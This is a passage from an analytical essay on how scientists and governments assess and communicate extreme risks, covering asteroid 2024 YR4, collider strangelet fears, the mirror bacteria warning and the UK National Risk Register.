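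The agencies explained this pattern while it was happening. On the day of the peak, ESA (2025) told readers that a rising probability was "an expected result" of better knowledge. The definition of level 3 also helped, because it includes the expectation that new observations will bring the asteroid down to level 0 (Live Science, *Just the tip of the iceberg*). Scientific American used the dramatic phrase "city killer" to describe the asteroid's size, but it also gave the odds of one in 32.

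The all-clear did not mean that the warning had been a mistake, because if the calculations are reliable, about one in 32 asteroids that reach such odds will hit. When the asteroid faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) ruled that out too in March 2026, using new observations from the James Webb Space Telescope.

### A colour for every catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger wanted a similar scale for all existential risks. Their paper, which the journal *Futures* published in 2018, gives each type of risk a colour based mainly on its chance of causing human extinction in the next 100 years. They match the colours to levels of action that two other researchers had proposed:

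| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | Asteroids |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public investment | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | Full-scale nuclear war |
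| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and sweeping regulation | Loss of control of AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 |

The wide bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a survey estimate of a 19% chance of extinction this century, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. They argue that officials would respond in almost the same way to a 5% chance of an asteroid impact as to a 25% chance. On their own scale, though, a 5% chance of extinction is orange and a 25% chance is red, and the actions listed for those colors are very different.

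A more serious difficulty is that the colours come from judgement. The paper cites an estimate of collider risk that would put colliders in white, but rates them green because the possible harm is so great and so much is unknown. It allows experts to agree on red for AI even if they cannot put a number on the risk. It also assumes that any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. That minimum is 100 to 1,000 times higher than an estimate the paper quotes from the climate scientist Luke Oman. He put the chance that no one would survive the most severe nuclear winter he had studied, with 150 million tonnes of soot, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

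Astronomers used new observations to lower the asteroid 2024 YR4 from level 3 to level 0 on the Torino scale within a week. No comparable observation could move AI from red to green, so a minister shown the chart would mostly learn what its creators believe. That may be worth knowing, but the chart looks like a measurement because it resembles the Torino scale.

### The collider and the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light, recreating matter as it existed just after the Big Bang. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the public scare to 1999, when a magazine article about the collider prompted letters from readers who feared it would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he raised the possibility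 that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own form of matter. He thought a disaster was not plausible, but reporters were soon asking about it.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) breaks the scenario into five steps. Stable strange matter would have to exist, and small pieces of it, called strangelets, would need a negative charge to attract atomic nuclei. The collider would have to produce a strangelet, which would then have to survive as it slowed down in the surrounding matter, and go on absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against the first three steps, but if those arguments were wrong, the last two were plausible.

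Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning a similar experiment, did their own analysis. Both groups supported their theoretical case with evidence from cosmic rays, particles that fly through space at close to the speed of light. Some are heavy nuclei, which have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, one would probably have destroyed the Moon by now.

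The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would fly off at high speed and might break up before it did any harm. Two beams that collide head-on could produce a much slower one. The CERN group therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The group calculated from this that the chance of a rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 1 in 50 million.

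The Brookhaven panel's most cautious calculation gave a much weaker limit of about 1 in 10,000, which the panel said left "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the panel might have reached that view. If RHIC were practically certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be about e<sup>−10,000</sup>, effectively zero. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, we would expect only one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's history, and the Moon would have had a chance of e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a practically certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

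### Nobody had said what risk was acceptable

Kent first circulated his paper in 2000, the year the collider started up. He mainly objected that the physicists had called their limits safe without saying how safe an experiment needed to be. He multiplied the limits by the world's population, then six billion, and found that the CERN figure allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. After he criticised the Brookhaven panel, it refined its most cautious limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Risk assessors routinely multiply probability by population, though the leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to do so here.

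To find a standard, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which required the risk of an accident that might kill about five people to stay below one in a million per year. For an accident that would kill six billion, the equivalent limit is about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. He thought the limit should be around 10<sup>−22</sup> if future generations count too. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent disagreed, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

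One earlier attempt to name a threshold came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, thought Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head".

Kent's numbers are upper limits on the risk, and the true risk could be zero. He did not assess the theoretical arguments, which the Brookhaven panel thought sufficient by themselves. He accepted that there were good reasons to think the danger was small or non-existent. His criticism was about who decides and by what standard. The panel withdrew the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised report.

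### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Then:

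P(X) = (10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues think that scientific arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. One analysis of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. A mistake can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

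In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a mistake in the safety argument for colliders. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10<sup>−12</sup> per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

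The formula matters much less for asteroids. When the chance of an impact is 3.1%, a one in a thousand chance of a flawed calculation can add at most 0.1 percentage points. Astronomers can also find their errors quickly by observing the asteroid again the next night. For colliders, the stated risks are far smaller than the chance of error. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine, would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a figure means little if the estimate may be wrong.

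The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings provided several for the LHC. In 2008 they argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that was also wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think the report should settle the matter.

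The least certain term in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The one in a thousand in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A hole in a proof of safety does not by itself make an experiment dangerous. If the chance of disaster after a failed argument were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for the LHC, so an official cannot use the formula to work out how dangerous a collider is. With the formula in mind, though, the official can usefully ask the physicists what else would have to go wrong if their main argument failed.

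### How low the bar should be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. Emergency departments already work this way. They examine many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack can be fatal. Price was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed warnings of extinction from AI as "fearmongering". He thinks the heavier burden of proof should fall on anyone who dismisses such a warning.

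His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers who had worked on its booster rockets argued for hours that it was too cold to fly safely. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had claimed that the risk of a catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100.

Price does not say exactly how much evidence is enough. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI. Applied to eight billion people, that rate still means 800 expected deaths, a figure Kent would certainly have rejected.

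One objection is that if we must act on even a tiny probability of extinction, anyone could stop almost anything by inventing a disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that this objection is reasonable but answers that we should consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues reply that opposite possibilities cancel out when neither has a plausible mechanism. For example, dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but so might not dropping it.

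These replies work better for the pencil scenario than for the strangelet scenario. The strangelet scenario had a mechanism, and a future Nobel laureate proposed it, though without believing it would happen. Many of the physicists best qualified to judge it wanted the experiment to go ahead, and a test based on expertise is less reliable when the experts have an interest in the answer.

A demand for a review should need much less justification than a demand to cancel a research programme, because cancelling is far more disruptive. A review takes a few independent scientists some months, so a specific mechanism that competent people cannot immediately rule out should be enough to justify one. Even a review has a drawback, though. Robert Jaffe, one of the four physicists on the Brookhaven panel, complained that by taking an absurd question seriously the director was "also legitimizing it",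 since people would assume that a panel meant there was a problem.

Kent's proposal would reduce that difficulty. He wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable limits long before any particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. Reviews would then be routine and would not suggest alarm. Johnson found that American law required no such process. Federal agencies largely decided for themselves whether their own experiments were safe enough, and he recommended letting judges hear challenges to those decisions.

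## Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria: scientists warning about their own field

Public worry about Brookhaven's collider began with letters from magazine readers, but in biology, scientists have often raised the alarm themselves, sometimes about their own or their colleagues' work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research group, spent 2017 and 2018 studying how to warn people of the worst biological dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of an unfamiliar danger, mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet but which some of the 38 had once hoped to make.

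### A danger without an agreed name

Schoch-Spana and colleagues, whose interviews about nuclear winter were one part of the Johns Hopkins project, began by interviewing a wider group of 44 experts from 19 disciplines and 11 countries over six months in 2017. The group included life scientists, historians of plague, doctors and security specialists. They were asked what counts as a "global catastrophic biological risk", how to prevent or contain one, and how to speak about it persuasively.

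The experts did not share a definition. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Some added malaria and HIV, which kill millions over many years, or a disease of crops or bees that would ruin the food supply. Others thought an engineered germ was more likely to do permanent damage, because humanity has recovered from every natural pandemic so far.

One interviewee put the threshold for an existential event at five billion deaths but doubted that such events needed separate treatment. The interviewee reasoned that an outbreak can kill 10,000 people only if nobody stops it after it has killed 1,000, so anyone worried about five billion deaths should work on outbreaks that kill a few thousand. In the formula p = c × g × e, this approach aims to reduce g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global.

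Several interviewees disliked the phrase "global catastrophic biological risk". One called it "a little bit of a mouthful", and others expected it to translate badly. People who had poorer countries in mind made the more serious complaint that the phrase can look like a "boutique interest of the developed world", because it usually leaves out the infections that already kill large numbers of people in those countries. One interviewee imagined such a country replying that it did not care about an organisation's focus on pandemics, because its children were dying of malaria and tuberculosis now.

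Schoch-Spana and colleagues therefore advised campaigners to say "pandemic", a word people in most countries already understand. They also advised pointing to present benefits, since the laboratories and clinics that would detect a new pandemic also help with cholera and malaria. Campaigners should always offer a solution, and should use moderate scenarios rather than the most extreme ones, which can leave people feeling helpless. Some later AI campaigns ignored this last piece of advice and led with extinction.

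A few interviewees disagreed with the emphasis on everyday benefits. One compared readiness for a rainy day in Florida with readiness for a major hurricane, and feared that if officials treated a global catastrophe as a larger version of a routine outbreak, they would never plan or pay for it properly. This is a good objection, because a country can run excellent malaria clinics and still be unable to make a new vaccine quickly. The project collected experts' opinions about what persuades officials, but did not test any of the messages on officials.

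### The anthrax letters and COVID-19

One of the project's historical cases was the American campaign about bioterrorism in the 1990s, which involved the researchers' own institution, the Johns Hopkins centre. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, founded the centre in 1998, under an earlier name, to draw attention to the threat.

The campaigners tried to make the danger tangible. One took a bottle of harmless white powder to his talks to show how easily anthrax would get through security. William Cohen, then secretary of defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could seriously harm a large city. In an exercise called Dark Winter, senior officials and security experts managed a simulated smallpox attack on the United States and saw how badly prepared the country was.

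Even so, one campaigner found it hard to get appointments with senior congressional staff. Then, from mid-September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One interviewee thought the letters had raised more awareness than all his own efforts. In 2004 Congress passed an act to speed up the development of vaccines and medicines against such attacks, and in 2006 it passed another on preparedness for pandemics and other emergencies.

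The letters were not the only cause. The campaigner who had struggled to get appointments remembered members of Congress contacting him on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington and before anyone knew about the anthrax. Still, the five anthrax deaths had an effect that a simulated epidemic had not, probably because the victims were real and the targets included senators' offices.

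Critics complained that the new attention to anthrax and smallpox took research money from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which were already killing many people. Officials also had to explain anthrax to the public when they barely understood it themselves. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, wrongly said on television that it could spread through water.

In 2019, Schoch-Spana and colleagues advised campaigners to be ready to use the attention that a crisis brings. COVID-19 emerged at the end of that year and killed more than seven million people by official counts. Governments could no longer dismiss a pandemic as a remote possibility, and they spent enormous sums on vaccines.

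Political support for preparing for the next pandemic did not last as well. In 2021 the White House proposed a preparedness plan costing $65 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided most of the money. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. By then the United States had announced it was leaving the organisation. That August, the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

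COVID-19 therefore supports the advice to act quickly in a crisis, while money is available. But it weakens the advice about wording, because "pandemic" now reminds many voters of arguments over closed schools, masks and compulsory vaccination, and is probably no longer the unifying word that the interviewees recommended in 2017. Familiarity with COVID-19 can also mislead planners, who may prepare for a similar disease when an engineered germ could be far more deadly.

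### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Evolution works by small changes and cannot reverse every molecule at once, so it could not produce a mirror bacterium, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

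In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that living things would have trouble defending themselves against mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise bacteria with molecules that fit parts of the invader, and these would fit mirror-image parts badly, as a right-hand glove fits a left hand. To make antibodies, the body usually also has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibody production.

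Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person, and the same could happen to animals and plants. Outdoors, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues think that enough of it has no handedness for them to grow in many places.

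They conclude that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They give a mechanism for each step but no probability, so they claim only that the scenario is plausible. They also do not say that every human would die. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the 38 authors, goes further in interviews and speaks of risking the entire future of humanity.

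### Trying to prove the scenario wrong

In *Opening remarks* to a scientific workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that scientists should consider this before starting work on it. Hardly anyone followed up on the letter because the technology seemed so far away.

By 2019 many biologists were keen to create mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 biologists and ethicists suggested bold projects for the National Science Foundation, the US research funding agency. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. The scientists hoped to learn how cells work and how life began, and to use the bacteria to make long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a synthetic cell specialist who attended, recalled that no immunologist or infectious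 disease specialist was in the room. Public funders in the United States, China and Germany later supported research in mirror biology.

Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate chemist who co-wrote the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that one motivation for trying to make mirror bacteria was "just that it's a challenge". The practical case for them had meanwhile weakened, because chemists could now make mirror molecules without bacteria.

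Esvelt had begun to study the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked. In late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat and asked them to refute it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unworried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he realised the trouble would start much earlier, when the body failed to notice the infection.

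The group published a 299-page technical report on feasibility and risks alongside the short article in Science. An official could read the article in a few minutes, and a specialist could check the reasoning in the report. Before publication, members briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. Glass told Ornes that they were trying "to not blindside anybody". Sagan, by contrast, had announced nuclear winter in a popular magazine before the scientific paper came out.

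The warning is more credible because several of the biologists who gave it were arguing against their own research, unlike the physicists who defended the collider. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, the first author of the Science article, had shared a National Science Foundation grant to explore mirror life.

But the 38 signatures are not independent, because the authors worked together and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the early work and also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists set up to continue the discussion. Nobody can test the whole scenario directly without making the organism.

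### The request and the response

Adamala and colleagues asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Safeguards might fail through evolution or human error, and another scientist could later remove them. New drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could protect every wild species. The group also wanted funders to refuse to support efforts to create mirror bacteria, and proposed controls on a few components that would bring researchers close to a living mirror cell. They recommended no new limits on research into mirror molecules for medicine, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue.

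Thomas Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, co-wrote the warning, but it follows only part of the centre's advice. It concerns an extreme scenario with an unfamiliar name and offers few everyday benefits. It does offer a clear, cheap solution. No company sells mirror bacteria and no army depends on them, so governments would give up far less by agreeing to the main request than by accepting the disarmament that Sagan wanted.

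The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign policy institute, reported that Germany's central biosafety committee had independently examined the analysis and supported its key findings. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts. The government published the meeting's notes, which are advice rather than policy, as *Mirror life* (2025). The experts wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce, so that rules against mirror organisms would not hold back useful chemistry.

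International bodies went further. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. In February 2026, WHO repeated the main concerns in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* and found few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity. In March, the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board published a short brief, *Mirror Life*, which recommends setting international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

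Scientists also discussed the subject at conferences, including one in Manchester in September 2025 and a workshop at the US National Academies later that month. Vogel's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a meeting near the US Capitol in October, where congressional staff joined scientists and ethicists. The Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop and supported several later events, according to the National Academies and *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). The number of meetings is therefore a poor guide to how many institutions became concerned on their own.

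The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a research funder, has said it will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe, while UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. Two of the scientists behind the warning nevertheless wrote in Think Global Health that all known research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. If they are right, the warning achieved its main aim without a new law, although a voluntary halt does not bind anyone who starts later.

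The RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on legislation and treaties now, because they take so long, and treat defences against a released organism as a limited fallback. One such defence is detection, which the scientists who issued the warning had also wanted studied. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible detection method.

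### Doubts about the danger and where to stop

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules and thinks that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said that the remaining steps need money and effort, not discoveries that may never come. Their views may be closer than they sound, since the scientists who issued the warning put the technology at least a decade away. The delay gives researchers time to check the argument. It also makes agreement easier, because no business depends on the technology yet.

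Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger. He told Ornes that mirror organisms were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of germs already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. This directly challenges one step of the scenario, and researchers can investigate it safely with mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. Such experiments could make the scenario more or less convincing, but could not settle how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean.

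The most practical disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror version because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes could make useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry can, and that they would still be far from a living organism. Medicine might lose some drugs if researchers gave up mirror ribosomes, though it would lose very little if they gave up mirror bacteria. WHO notes that some scientists consider mirror ribosomes a red line, but it doesn't endorse that view.

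Esvelt bases the case for priority on the size of the possible loss, arguing that a small fraction of the economy is not worth risking the future of humanity. That reasoning is open to the "Pascal's mugging" objection. The case for banning mirror bacteria does not depend on his argument, because the bacteria's benefits are so small that even a low probability of disaster would outweigh them. The case for banning mirror ribosomes needs better evidence, since a ban might deprive patients of some benefit.

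### What an attacker might learn

Officials find a specific scenario more convincing than a vague one, but the details may also help someone who wants to carry it out. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an "information hazard". The bioterrorism campaigners largely avoided it in Dark Winter by focusing on the response to an attack. Players could learn that the country had too little vaccine without learning how to make a weapon.

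The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were less able to do this, because officials would ask whether anyone could make the organism. They published their full technical report, including the analysis of feasibility. The Science article does not explain how they weighed the risk of helping an attacker, but there were good reasons for openness. Nobody can make mirror bacteria today, and doing so would take large investments and major advances. The basic idea had been public since 1992. Researchers unaware of the danger were also working towards mirror bacteria, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites the technical report's warning that well-intentioned science would probably create mirror life by default.

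A secret warning would have reached few of those researchers, and independent critics could not have checked it. But openness is also risky. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and co-author, has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published". He might have meant that one more report would make little difference, or that scientists had already published too much.

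The scientists also suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of some of the materials involved. They wanted any research on defences to be open and international, and to avoid making mirror bacteria or their key precursors. Secret work on defences could look like a weapons programme, as critics of American biodefence had warned after 2001.

The decision to publish technical details about mirror bacteria is not a safe model for warnings about engineered viruses. Schoch-Spana and colleagues mention experiments that altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Scientists have already done both, so the technical details could help an attacker much sooner than details about mirror bacteria could. For threats like these, it makes more sense to show the technical evidence privately to officials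 and qualified reviewers, and to publish a scenario that begins after the outbreak.

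## How governments assess extreme risks: national registers and official reports

Several governments have a standing procedure for comparing dangers, so that officials can weigh a pandemic against a flood or a power cut. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document coordinated by the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and has 95 entries.

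### From a department's proposal to a place on the grid

A risk usually enters the assessment when a government department proposes it. According to an internal manual that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, the department had to give its reasons and cite its sources. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the risk's consequences differed from those of risks already listed. The department that "owns" a risk is responsible for scoring it.

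The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the manual describes as "challenging yet plausible". Every risk needs one because officials might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Panels of outside experts and government specialists then look for gaps and inconsistent scores.

To score likelihood, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks, since attackers' plans change faster. For accidents and natural hazards, the owner bases this estimate on data and models. For attacks, officials judge how much someone wants to carry one out, whether they could, and how vulnerable the target is.

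Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven into one. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these scales:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
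| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two final scores determine the risk's position on a grid of 25 squares, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side.

### The pandemic entry

A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood in the 2026 register, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The likelihood score means a chance of 5 to 25% within five years, or roughly 1 to 6% a year. The 2025 edition set out the scenario in more detail. It assumed that half the population would fall ill, that 4% of those people would need hospital care and that 2.5% would die. For a population of about 67 million:

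- 67 million × 50% = 33.5 million people ill
- 33.5 million × 4% = 1.34 million in hospital
- 33.5 million × 2.5% ≈ 840,000 deaths

The Department of Health and Social Care, the lead department for this risk, repeats these figures in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The figures describe an "unmitigated" pandemic, in which neither public caution nor government measures slow the disease, so they are a poor forecast but useful for planning. A hospital manager can compare 1.34 million patients with the beds available. The entry also lists what the country would need, including contact tracing, protective equipment, fast vaccine development and plans for handling the dead.

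COVID-19 exposed a weakness in relying on one scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. The 2025 entry also lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection.

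### What the grid leaves out

The internal manual set a minimum likelihood. In general, a risk needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than about 420 metres is only half that, and neither asteroids nor comets appear in the 2025 register. (The manual also writes 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million. Errors of this kind are easy to make with very small probabilities.)

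Officials could also set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it. This is reasonable for a document that has to quantify every risk it includes, but it makes unprecedented dangers more likely to be left out. If a risk is left off the list because nobody knows how likely it is, a minister reading the list could easily conclude that it is unlikely.

The technology to make mirror bacteria is also probably at least ten years away, so a five-year assessment would put the likelihood of this risk close to zero. Yet the risk is easiest to prevent before anyone has the technology. There is a case for leaving it out of a register meant for emergency planners, since ambulance services can do nothing about it now, provided that another part of government takes responsibility for prevention.

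On the impact scale, any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, which is 5. The upper limit of each lower band is about five times that of the band before it. If the bands continued in the same way, the pandemic with 840,000 deaths would score 9, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11, and human extinction would score 14. In the 2026 register, a failure of the water supply has the same overall impact score as a pandemic. The water supply failure had the lowest score in the 2025 edition, but officials raised it after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

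The ceiling hardly matters to a local emergency planner, because any event that scores 5 would overwhelm local services. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to distinguish 1,001 deaths from 67 million.

The scores also mainly measure harm to Britain. The register includes a "nuclear miscalculation" between countries other than Britain and its allies, and gives it an impact of 4, lower than the water failure. Most of the people who might starve after a war between India and Pakistan live outside Britain, so their deaths would barely affect such a score.

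### The Lords report and the changes since

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report published in December 2021, criticised the government's risk assessment system. The committee thought the government did not look far enough ahead and paid too little attention to unlikely disasters with very large effects. It also objected that secrecy made it hard for outsiders to correct mistakes and for local services to prepare. It wanted the government to publish its assessments by default, examine the country's vulnerabilities as well as the hazards it faced, and set up an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer.

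In March 2022 the government accepted much of the general argument and pointed to a review of the method that was already under way. It did not set up the proposed office, but later that year it created a Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office. A chief risk officer with a separate office might have found it easier to criticise ministers than an official who works for them.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method, recommended a wider range of scenarios and more attention to how risks depend on one another. The 2023 register was the first to share the classified assessment's structure, and the Cabinet Office (2023) said it had declassified more information about risk than ever before. These changes answered the complaint about secrecy fairly well. The assessment period for accidents and natural hazards also grew from two years to five, but this helped less because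 it still excludes most of the technologies that worry existential risk researchers.

The government now assesses "chronic" risks, which weaken a country over years, separately from "acute" risks, which are events that need an emergency response. The 2025 register listed 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of AI, and the government published its Chronic Risks Analysis later that year. Officials do not put these risks on the grid, because a gradual process has no single moment whose probability they could estimate. Treating them separately is a sensible answer to the problem that Liu and colleagues raised about "boring apocalypses". Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen each acute risk.

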